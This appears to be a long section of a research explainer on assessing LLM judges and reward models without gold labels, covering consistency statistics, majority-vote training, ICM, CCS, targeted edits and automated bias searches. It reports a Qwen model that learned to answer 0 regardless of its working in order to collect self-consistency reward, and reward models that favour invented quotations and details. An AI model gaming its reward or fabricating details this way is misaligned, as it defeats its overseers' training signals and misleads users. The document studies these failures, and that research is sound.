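Internal-consistency coefficients can also seem to measure a judge's accuracy without gold labels. Zhu tested one of the best known, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), on Claude Haiku 4.5's checklist verdicts. Zhu had built each science answer from a random selection of the ten statements on its checklist, so he or she knew the correct verdict for every item. The judge was lenient, giving credit for 10.4% of the missing statements and overlooking only 0.1% of those present.

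For a checklist of K items, the coefficient is

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − V / s²)

where s² is the variance of the answers' total scores and V is the sum of the variances of the individual items. If the items are unrelated, the two quantities are about equal and the coefficient is close to zero. If answers that meet one item also tend to meet the others, the totals spread out and the coefficient rises.

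KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. Because a perfect grader would get nearly the same value as the judge, 0.52 does not measure the judge's reliability.

The coefficient cannot separate the judge's errors from real differences between answers or items, because the data contain only one judge using one prompt. That judge gives a verdict on every item for every answer. An answer looks better than it is if the judge is too generous to it, and an item looks easier than it is if the judge is too generous on it. Varying the prompt would isolate only the effect of its wording.

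The close match between the two coefficients was partly luck. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's own error rates, KR-20 fell to an average of 0.470. The judge's real errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which raised the coefficient. In simulations with the judge's overall error rate of 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality. If all the answers are about equally good, even an excellent judge gets a coefficient near zero.

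Two related statistics have the same weakness. The dependability index compares the squared distance of answers from the pass mark as it truly is with the squared distance as it appears. The Livingston–Lewis method estimates how often a pass or fail would be correct if the checklist were a sample from a much longer one. The table gives the results for a pass mark of five items.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
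|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual accuracy of pass or fail | 0.928 | 1.000 |

The lenient judge gets higher values than a perfect grader on two of these statistics. Its dependability index is probably higher because leniency raised the average total from about 5.5 to 6.0, further above the pass mark. With a pass mark of seven, leniency instead moves the average closer to the mark, and the judge's index is lower than the perfect grader's (0.608 against 0.673).

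Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, avoid part of this problem by adding typos, line breaks and synonyms to the prompt. They compare a judge with human raters only after it has passed two tests of consistency. One test requires a reliability above 0.7, where

reliability = variance in estimated quality / (variance in estimated quality + uncertainty)

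They treat a lower value as a sign that the model is fundamentally unsuited to judging. Zhu objects that the value also depends on how much the answers in the test vary in quality. If the variance in quality is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.25, the reliability is 0.80 and the judge passes. If the answers are more alike, with a variance of 0.4, the reliability falls to 0.62 and the same judge fails.

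### Using a consistency score

A developer can reject a grader for poor consistency without collecting any labels. Swapping the answers proved that at least 18% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts on JudgeBench were wrong, which rules it out for a developer who needs fewer errors than that. SAGE's correlations also support using consistency to shorten a list of judges that differ widely in ability, provided they all grade the same answers.

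Inconsistent verdicts are also a good place to start checking. In Zhang and colleagues' data, someone who reviewed only the low-consistency answers, about 10% of the total, would have found 40% of the errors. A third of those answers were wrong, compared with about one in twelve in a random sample.

A good consistency score doesn't justify leaving the consistent verdicts unchecked. The score would be the same whether 3% or 30% of them were wrong. Requiring more agreement can't remove errors that the grader makes every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small sample before using a consistency filter in a new field, to estimate how many errors would pass it.

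## What happens when graders are made more consistent?

Developers who find contradictions in a grader's verdicts often try to remove them, but this can make the verdicts less accurate. Suppose the grader that adds one point for every 100 words also adds two points to whichever answer comes first. Answer A deserves a 7 and has 100 words, while answer B deserves a 6 and has 300 words.

| Order | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
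|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 10 | 9 | A |
| B first | 8 | 11 | B |
| Average of both orders | 9 | 10 | B |

Before averaging, the grader contradicts itself and is right half the time. Averaging makes it consistent, but it then picks the wrong answer every time.

Averaging works on position bias because each answer gets the bonus for coming first once. The length bonus is the same in both orders, so averaging leaves it unchanged. If the two answers had been the same length, averaging would have made the grader right every time. Averaging therefore helps only if the grader's remaining preferences mostly track quality.

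### Fitting a single ranking

Developers also combine many comparisons into one ranking, usually with Elo ratings or the Bradley–Terry model. This removes cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and averages out random errors. But a grader that adds points for length produces no cycles, and the fitted ratings reproduce its ranking, including the bias toward longer answers.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied how much information this step hides. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, and had four LLM judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judges also gave an overall verdict, which the researchers tried to predict from the five separate ratings:

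overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + … + b₅ × style + error

On average, about 55% of the variance in the overall verdicts remained unexplained, even when the researchers allowed for more complicated combinations of the ratings. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. After the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the simple equation explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues conclude that Elo hides real uncertainty by forcing the preferences to be transitive.

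Forced transitivity is probably only part of the explanation. An Elo rating combines a model's results on hundreds of requests, so independent errors on single requests would mostly cancel out even without forced transitivity. The finding still shows that a tidy ranking is poor evidence that the judge followed its instructions on each request.

Neither percentage measures accuracy. If a judge gives long answers extra credit on all five criteria and in its overall verdict, the equation will count the effect of length as explained. Most correlations between the judges' ratings on different criteria were above 0.93. A general preference for long answers could produce that pattern, but so could answers that really are good or bad in every respect.

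### Taking a majority vote

Majority voting removes errors that change from one run to the next, but not a consistent bias toward longer answers. Giving more weight to confident votes doesn't seem to help either. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes, with eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote.

Developers can also use a majority vote to train a model without gold labels. The model answers each question several times, and the answers that match the most common one earn a reward. This often works well, even though the most common answer is sometimes wrong.

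Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the changes to the model computed from hundreds of questions. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their combined push grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the combined push from the correct labels grows in proportion to that number. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 makes the correct push 100 times larger and the random one only 10 times larger. The combined push from errors that share a direction also becomes 100 times larger, so adding questions doesn't dilute it.

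If each gold label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, then on average

training step = (1 − 2ε) × (training step with correct labels)

When 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the average training step is 40% of its normal size but points in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the direction stayed the same when they randomly reversed up to 30% of the gold labels on maths problems. They then reversed the same share by length, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, and the training step no longer pointed in the correct direction.

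The errors in the models' own majority votes behaved like the random errors. On all five models tested, the average training step from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the step from gold labels, within the margin of error. Training with gold labels still produced a more accurate final model. A learned reward model was measurably worse than majority votes at matching the gold-label direction. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the reward model favouring the same kind of answer on every question.

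A model can also learn to agree with itself without being right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes training runs that improve at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to give 0 as its final answer to science problems. On one problem, it worked out the correct answer of 68.4 grams but still finished with 0, and it earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. In a less extreme case from *From the Inside Out* (2026), training on competition maths made a larger Qwen model's answers more consistent but no more accurate.

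### Filtering out circular training data

Some developers train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger one. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, suspected that the small judge also learns the larger one's circular preferences, so they removed the verdicts responsible before training. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare every pair of answers to a question in both orders, and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict.
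2. Find groups of answers connected by cycles.
3. Rank the answers in each group by their number of wins, with equal numbers counting as ties.
4. Keep only the verdicts that agree with the resulting order.

The filtering removed about 20% of the training data. The researchers then trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full data and another on the filtered data. Filtering reduced the share of answers in cycles from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing 20% of the data at random had little effect, so the improvement in consistency came from which verdicts were removed.

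Agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. With training data from one of the five sources, agreement didn't rise at all, although the share of answers in cycles fell by 15.6 percentage points. The filtered judges also became more consistent than Qwen2.5-Max, the model that had supplied their training data. Qwen2.5-Max had 68.0% of its answers in cycles but agreed with human raters 68.9% of the time, slightly more often than the filtered judges did on average. Consistency may help predict accuracy when judges haven't been trained for it, but these results suggest that it is a weaker guide once they have.

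Filtering can even remove the verdicts that contradict a bias. Suppose four answers get worse as they get longer. A judge picks the longer answer in every pair except one, where it correctly prefers the shortest answer to the longest. That correct verdict creates a cycle. The two longest answers have two wins each and the two shortest have one each, so the filter discards the correct verdict. It also discards two wrong verdicts because the answers involved have equal numbers of wins. The three verdicts left as training data all favour the longer answer. If the judge had picked the longer answer every time, there would have been no cycle and the filter would have kept every verdict.

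### Searching for consistent labels

Other methods use consistency to generate labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches a language model's internal activations for information about whether statements are true. It turns a yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small classifier, called a probe, then uses the model's activations for each text to estimate the probability that the text is true.

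If p₁ is the probability for the text ending in "Yes" and p₂ the probability for the one ending in "No", training minimises this loss, summed over all the questions:

loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [the smaller of p₁ and p₂]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could satisfy that by always answering 50%, so the second term rewards it for making one probability close to zero. The loss uses no gold labels.

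In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could set p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 when a question contains an even number of words, and p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1 when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. A probe that gets every question wrong can also have zero loss. This is a special case of the general proof that consistency alone cannot identify quality.

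The theorem doesn't determine which feature a probe will learn in practice, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A probe may be unable to express some features, and training may favour others. The researchers therefore tested the method on film reviews, using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, the probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers then randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to identify the added word with 100% accuracy.

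A more realistic version added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In another test, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text the probe had to classify, but almost half of the CCS probes predicted her view when the text was about a company. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, so chance determined which of two consistent features each one found.

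A classifier trained on gold labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but nothing in the search favored it. Two simpler methods, which find the main pattern in the activations without using consistency, also learned to detect "Banana" and "Shed". This suggests that the consistency requirement had little influence on what the probes learned.

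### Internal coherence maximization

A newer method asks for more than agreement between a statement and its negation. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, labels a whole dataset so that a pretrained language model can predict each label from all the others. It gives a set of labels the score

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

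where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to a maths problem both labelled as correct. Without this penalty, the search could label every example "true", which makes the labels easy to predict but useless. On one dataset, that almost always happened when the researchers removed the penalty.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label given the others, and resolves any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

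Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of CCS and of the same Llama models trained on other labels.

| Task | ICM | Other labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human rater per pair) | 53.0% |

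The researchers also used ICM to build a grader. They labelled 5,000 pairs of answers with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. However, the scores came from a third reward model, so a bias that the reward models shared could have raised the assistant's score.

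A direct test of the reward models was less favourable. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult sets of questions it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others scored close to chance.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The contradiction rule required two answers to the same question to receive the same label whenever their gold labels matched, so the search used information from the gold labels. If the model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule could correctly label other answers that the model was unsure about. The maths and Alpaca tasks didn't have this problem. But when the researchers reran ICM on Alpaca with the published code, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell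 to about 46%.

They also found that much simpler methods came close to the published results. One used the model's own predictions as examples for the next round, removing contradictions after each round. Training on the resulting labels closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on gold labels. Increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points with gold labels, while the methods without gold labels mostly stopped improving or collapsed.

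*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why such methods can work. The pretrained model has already learned much about which answers belong together, and the search uses that knowledge. The paper proves a minimum level of accuracy for a related method that also uses some gold labels. This guarantee is strongest when the pretrained model closely matches the source of the correct answers.

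In one experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems in light of one another. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but the runs' peak accuracies averaged 45.9%. Those peaks are partly luck, since each is the highest of many noisy results. Still, Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early to avoid answers that fit together well but are less accurate. A developer without gold labels would find it hard to know when to stop.

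ICM can only find a concept that is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with an imaginary reader who always prefers poems that mention the sun. Labels that follow this rule are perfectly consistent, but ICM did no better than random guessing. No person could have guessed the rule either, because the instructions were only to choose the better poem. For a developer who wants an unbiased grader, the more serious problem is that labels following a biased rule, such as "the longer answer is better", are also consistent and could score highly if length is prominent in the model.

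### When quality is not the most prominent feature

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how features unrelated to correctness affect accuracy. They took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, chose one solution at random, and added a statement that a character agreed with it. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to the chosen solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. None of the three features indicated which solution was correct, so the character's opinion probably had a larger effect because it was more prominent to the model.

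They tested the method of feeding predictions back in as examples, along with CCS and several other probes. They did not test ICM itself, which takes more compute than feeding predictions back in.

Clear instructions didn't solve the problem. On a set of political statements, the methods did well when the prompt asked about political leaning. When it asked whether the statements were factually correct, almost all the methods still produced labels that matched political leaning better than the facts. These methods find the most prominent consistent feature, which may not be the quality the developer wants to measure.

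Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many probes would help, since at least some of them might track the truth, but it didn't help reliably. One kind of combination followed the facts on the political statements. But when the task was to find sexually explicit comments, the same kind of combination matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their explicitness.

The methods were also poor at separating safe computer commands from malicious ones, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, attributes this to prominent features such as answer length. The researchers could see the failure because they had gold labels for the test. A developer who used these methods because no such labels existed would see only consistent verdicts.

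## Can a targeted edit expose a consistent bias?

A developer can edit an answer and see how its score changes, rather than only collecting verdicts on existing answers. If padding an answer raises its score, the two scores appear to contradict each other, which seems to refute the claim that consistency checks cannot find length bias.

However, the two scores conflict only for someone who knows that the added words are worthless. The developer supplied that knowledge and also chose to vary length rather than something else.

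Targeted edits are still very useful, because this knowledge is often easier to get than a gold label. Leaving out noise, an edit has this effect:

change in score = change in quality + change in bias

If a developer pads an answer and knows that its quality stayed the same, they can attribute the whole change in score to bias without knowing what score the answer deserved. If they know only that the padding didn't improve the answer, and may have made it slightly worse, the bias still grew by at least as much as the score.

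The equation also shows that padding won't expose leniency. A grader that adds two points to every answer adds them both before and after the edit, so they cancel out. To expose leniency, the developer could put a serious error into a good answer and see whether it still passes. They know the correct verdict because they made the error.

### Two kinds of edit

Padding and inserted errors are examples of two types of test from CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output. For example, replacing one place name with another shouldn't change whether a model classifies a sentence as positive or negative. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted both from metamorphic testing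 in software. Both work on unlabelled data, as they point out, but someone must still decide how each edit should affect the output.

That decision sometimes requires a gold label after all. Fein and colleagues added a hedge to answers, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". On a right answer, the hedge is unnecessary and shouldn't raise the score. On a wrong answer, it warns the reader and should raise the score, or at least not lower it. They therefore expected a good reward model to produce this order:

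right ≥ right with hedge ≥ wrong with hedge ≥ wrong

All five of their reward models instead tended to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Only someone who knew which answers were wrong could have recognised this as a mistake.

### Stable verdicts that miss real changes

Chen and colleagues argue that research on LLM judges has concentrated on edits that should leave the verdict alone. They measured how the same judges respond to both kinds of edit:

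invariance = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A perfect judge scores 1 on both invariance and sensitivity. Neither score limits the other. A judge that passes everything has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both average 0.5, so a single averaged score can't distinguish the two failures.

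The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some meaningful edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made a claim more forceful by removing a hedge, dropping a condition or adding a word like "substantially". The harmless edits changed the formatting, the order of clauses or the formality.

If a language model had decided which edits were meaningful, the experiment would only have tested whether models agree with one another. Chen and colleagues therefore gave people the final say:

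1. A model from one family writes the edit.
2. A model from a second family checks that the facts are the same and that only the intended feature has changed.
3. Three people independently decide whether either version claims more than the evidence supports.
4. Models from other families act as the judges.

The annotators saw the two sentences in random order, without knowing which was edited. They also had to quote the words that went too far. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.2% of the time. A majority of annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to be meaningful, and the test used only those.

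The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and applied their own cut-offs to turn the scores into verdicts. They chose cut-offs that gave every judge an invariance of at least 0.90, with these results:

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
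| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of harmless edits and 31.9% of meaningful ones. They did react to the meaning of the claims, but they missed about two-thirds of the meaningful edits. The two judges least affected by harmless edits were also the least sensitive to meaningful ones, so a developer who tested only with harmless edits would have chosen one of them.

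Some of this insensitivity may come from the cut-offs, because a judge could lower its score in response to a change without crossing one. GLM-4.7 Flash gave such coarse scores that only two cut-offs were usable, so the researchers couldn't compare it with the others at a lower invariance, where it might have detected more changes. Most of the judges were also small or inexpensive models, and the study used only one criterion, so the average may not apply to the strongest current judges or to other kinds of grading.

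The judges detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it more forceful (38.3% against 26.2%). Strengthening a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", changed 44.5% of verdicts, but removing a hedge changed only 21.0%. A judge that does not detect missing hedges consistently gives overconfident claims the same credit as careful ones, and none of the five standard checks would reveal this error.

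### Reversing the criterion

A tester can also leave the answer alone and edit the grading criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict a judge's verdicts well above chance from the criterion alone. This might be harmless, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. The researchers therefore reversed the criteria to test whether the judge was applying them.

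One experiment used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with criteria written by clinicians. A small Mistral model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B judged the same answer against both versions. The verdict was expected to change every time, but it changed for only 16.8% of answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those written by a Llama model.

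| Verdicts under the two criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One pass and one fail | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Fail both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Pass both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues count every unchanged verdict as a failure to follow the criterion, but many of the double fails could be correct. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor today, and the reversed one requires it to advise against this. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both. The researchers checked by hand that the meanings were opposite, but that doesn't rule out such cases. Double passes, which were rare, are clearer evidence of error because an answer can't meet two opposite requirements. The test therefore doesn't show that the judge was wrong 83% or 68% of the time.

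Their second experiment is easier to interpret. They kept the criterion fixed and had the Mistral model write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8%. Including pairs where both answers passed, it accepted 59% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. Tossing a coin for each answer would have got 25% of the pairs right, so the judge did better than chance, but not by much.

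Qwen2.5 7B is a small, older model, and some of the Mistral model's answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The experiment also shows why the direction of a change matters. Chen and colleagues count any change of verdict as sensitivity, so this judge would score 55.6%, even though almost a third of its changes were in the wrong direction.

### When an edit changes more than intended

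Chen and colleagues had planned to include padding among their harmless edits but had to abandon it. The model that wrote the padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but assert something that the evidence doesn't. For 67.4% of the edits in the first batch, a majority of annotators thought the edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. These edits had already passed a check by a model from a different family, so both models had missed the problem. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't help, but a simple program that searched for the forbidden phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

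The annotators still disagreed about the remaining edits. One thought that adding a more precise description of something already named changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude any type of edit on which agreement fell below 75%. This excluded both types that added length, so their invariance scores contain no evidence about length bias.

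Other tests rely more heavily on the model that writes the edits. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of scoring biases, tells a language model to lengthen answers by adding explanatory or transitional phrases without changing the meaning. Chen and colleagues' experience suggests that this instruction isn't enough by itself. If the added phrases make a claim stronger or clearer, a change in the score may be justified.

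In an example from *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining reward models' scores, a user asks why cattle can fly. The original answer is confused and at one point suggests that cattle have wings. To test whether the reward model favours answers that begin with a direct reply, *RewardExplainer* used a language model to insert "No—cattle cannot fly." at the start. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the new sentence also clearly corrects the user's mistake, which the original never did, so the reward model may have been responding to the better content rather than the direct opening.

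A language model asked to add a feature to an answer may also fix typos or smooth out the prose, and a grader may like the result for those reasons. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, therefore have the model rewrite each answer twice, once with the feature and once without it, and compare the two rewrites. If the model makes the same unintended changes in both, those changes cancel out. The researchers also use rewriting models from three companies, so that a result is less likely to come from the way one model rewrites.

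These precautions don't help if all the models make the same mistake about what counts as a harmless edit, and neither does having a language model check the edits. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5 mini wrote edits, which it and GPT-4.1 mini then rated. The average ratings were above 9 out of 10, but GPT-5 mini was rating its own work and GPT-4.1 mini came from the same company. Human checks are slower, but those by Chen and colleagues found a problem that a second model had missed.

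### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Testers can only edit features they have thought of. Most test collections start from a fixed list of biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), for example, creates test cases for attractive but superficial style, for misleading context such as claims about what most people prefer, and for authors' stated identities. A judge could pass all these tests and still have a bias that isn't on the list.

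Several recent methods use language models to extend the list. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, start with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs where the better answer is known. Their search repeats four steps:

1. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse answers so that they display one of the known biases.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its verdicts.
3. The judge explains its mistaken verdicts in more depth, and the teacher looks for new biases in these explanations.
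4. The teacher adds each suspected bias to the worse answers in JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

This produced between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small open models. They included preferences for unusual information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly. Adding the biases to JudgeBench raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

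Both results are probably too high. Lai and colleagues count any increase in the error rate as confirming a bias, but an edit with no real effect would produce an increase about half the time by chance. They also calculated the 6.9-point average on the same questions they used to select the biases, which favours biases that happened to raise the error rate on those questions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searches for hidden influences on models' decisions in a similar way, uses statistical tests that correct for the number of hypotheses tried.

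Wang and colleagues also use such tests, and they confirm their findings on new questions. Their method shows a language model some answers with their rewards and asks which features the high-scoring ones share. It doesn't mention bias, since that might prompt the model to repeat biases it has read about. For each proposed feature A, they then measure two quantities on pairs of rewritten answers:

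R(A) = average reward with the feature − average reward without it

J(A) = share of pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers the answer with the feature

The paper calls a feature A a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favors the feature and Claude doesn't. A language model then proposes variations on the most promising features, and the process repeats.

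This search found that Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, gave higher rewards to answers with extra spaces between words, a preference few people would have thought to test. A typo in one sampled answer led the search to try spelling errors and then repeated words, both of which lowered the reward. Extra spaces, tried next, raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, but Claude chose the triple-spaced version in only 3% of pairs.

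More importantly for training, when users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model favoured answers with a brief, uncited quotation attributed to a named official or agency. Wang and colleagues then added specific invented details to answers. This raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although Claude preferred the answers with these details in only 15.6% of pairs.

The search proposed 17 biases across 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on new questions for both the reward model and Claude. The search probably missed others. When the researchers planted biases, the first step found them most reliably if only some of the sampled answers had the relevant feature. If none of the samples has a feature, the search can find it only through later variations, as it did with the triple spaces.

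He and colleagues train a small language model to propose explanations for a reward model's preferences. Given a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, the small model lists features that might account for the difference, such as a friendly tone or a numbered list. They test each explanation with two edits. Adding the feature to the low-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the high-scoring answer should lower its score.

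After the model was trained on the results of such tests, its explanations passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the models involved. If edits moved scores up or down at random, 25% would pass. Because more than half of the explanations failed even after this training, a plausible explanation still needs testing before a developer acts on it.

A feature that passes both tests affects the score, but it isn't necessarily a bias. For example, RM-Mistral-7B, one of the reward models, favoured answers that dealt directly with the question, which is reasonable. To find biases, He and colleagues kept only the features from pairs where the reward model had disagreed with a human preference, then used GPT-5.5 to group and filter them. For RM-Mistral-7B, this left six suspected biases, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details and assertive wording.

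These automated searches make it easier to find features that affect the score, but they all need a reference outside the grader to tell which features should affect it. Lai and colleagues use known correct answers, Wang and colleagues use Claude, and He and colleagues use human preferences. If the reference has the same bias as the grader, the search can miss it. For example, if Claude also preferred confident answers, J(A) would be above 0.5 and Wang and colleagues' method would discard confidence as a candidate.

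He and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models they had tested. They added the suspected biases to answers that people had rejected, then trained each model to keep preferring the better answer. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to misleading features, RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of that gain didn't depend on finding the biases. More of the gain depended on the targeted data in a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with that data and to 70.1% with ordinary data.

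### Correcting for length without editing

Developers can also try to remove length bias statistically, using verdicts they already have. The best-known example is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. AlpacaEval's judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The correction fits an equation to its verdicts, which in simplified form is

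log-odds of winning = difference between the models + a × (difference in length) + effect of the instruction

where a is the estimated effect of length. The length difference is then set to zero, and the equation predicts how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long.

Suppose a model's answers are 200 words longer than the reference model's, and the fitted equation adds 0.5 to the model's log-odds of winning for each extra 100 words. If the other terms are zero, the log-odds are 1 and the model wins 73% of comparisons. Removing the length term lowers the log-odds to 0, which gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

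This avoids the problems of rewriting, because nobody has to pad an answer or check that its meaning hasn't changed. But it assumes that longer answers don't win because they are better. The equation's estimate of a depends on whether a model wins more often on instructions where its answers are unusually long, and a model may write more on instructions where it has more to say. If the extra words in the example were all useful and the judge was unbiased, 73% was the right win rate and the correction wrongly lowered it.

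The verdicts can't show which case applies, for the same reason they couldn't separate quality from length bias in the Bradley–Terry model. The correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena, which suggests the assumption was useful there. The assumption could still fail on tasks where thorough answers are better.

A correction that works for a ranking may also fail when a grader chooses between answers to one question. Fein and colleagues point out that length corrections for reward models usually rely on a relationship between length and score estimated from many prompts together. If that relationship is weaker among answers to the same prompt, subtracting the estimated effect would penalise long answers too heavily when the system picks the best of several candidates.

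Targeted edits can help test the statistical assumption. A developer could pad a sample of answers, have people confirm that the padding adds nothing, and measure how much the grader's preference shifts. If 100 words of confirmed padding move the log-odds by much less than a, some of the apparent length effect probably reflects quality, and the full correction would remove too much.

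## Does comparing several graders help?

A second grader can expose a bias that it doesn't share. Suppose one grader adds a point for every 100 words and another ignores length, but both judge quality perfectly. The gap between their scores for the same answer is

(quality + bias₁) − (quality + bias₂) = bias₁ − bias₂

If one grader adds a point for every 100 words, a second adds none, and they otherwise score alike, subtracting one score from the other cancels out quality. A developer without gold labels can then see the gap grow by one point with every 100 words. But the gap measures only the difference between the two biases. If the second grader adds 0.8 points per 100 words, the gap grows by 0.2, and if it adds a full point, the two graders never disagree. The gap also doesn't show which grader is wrong, because the scores would be the same if every 100 words deserved a point and the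 second grader failed to award it.

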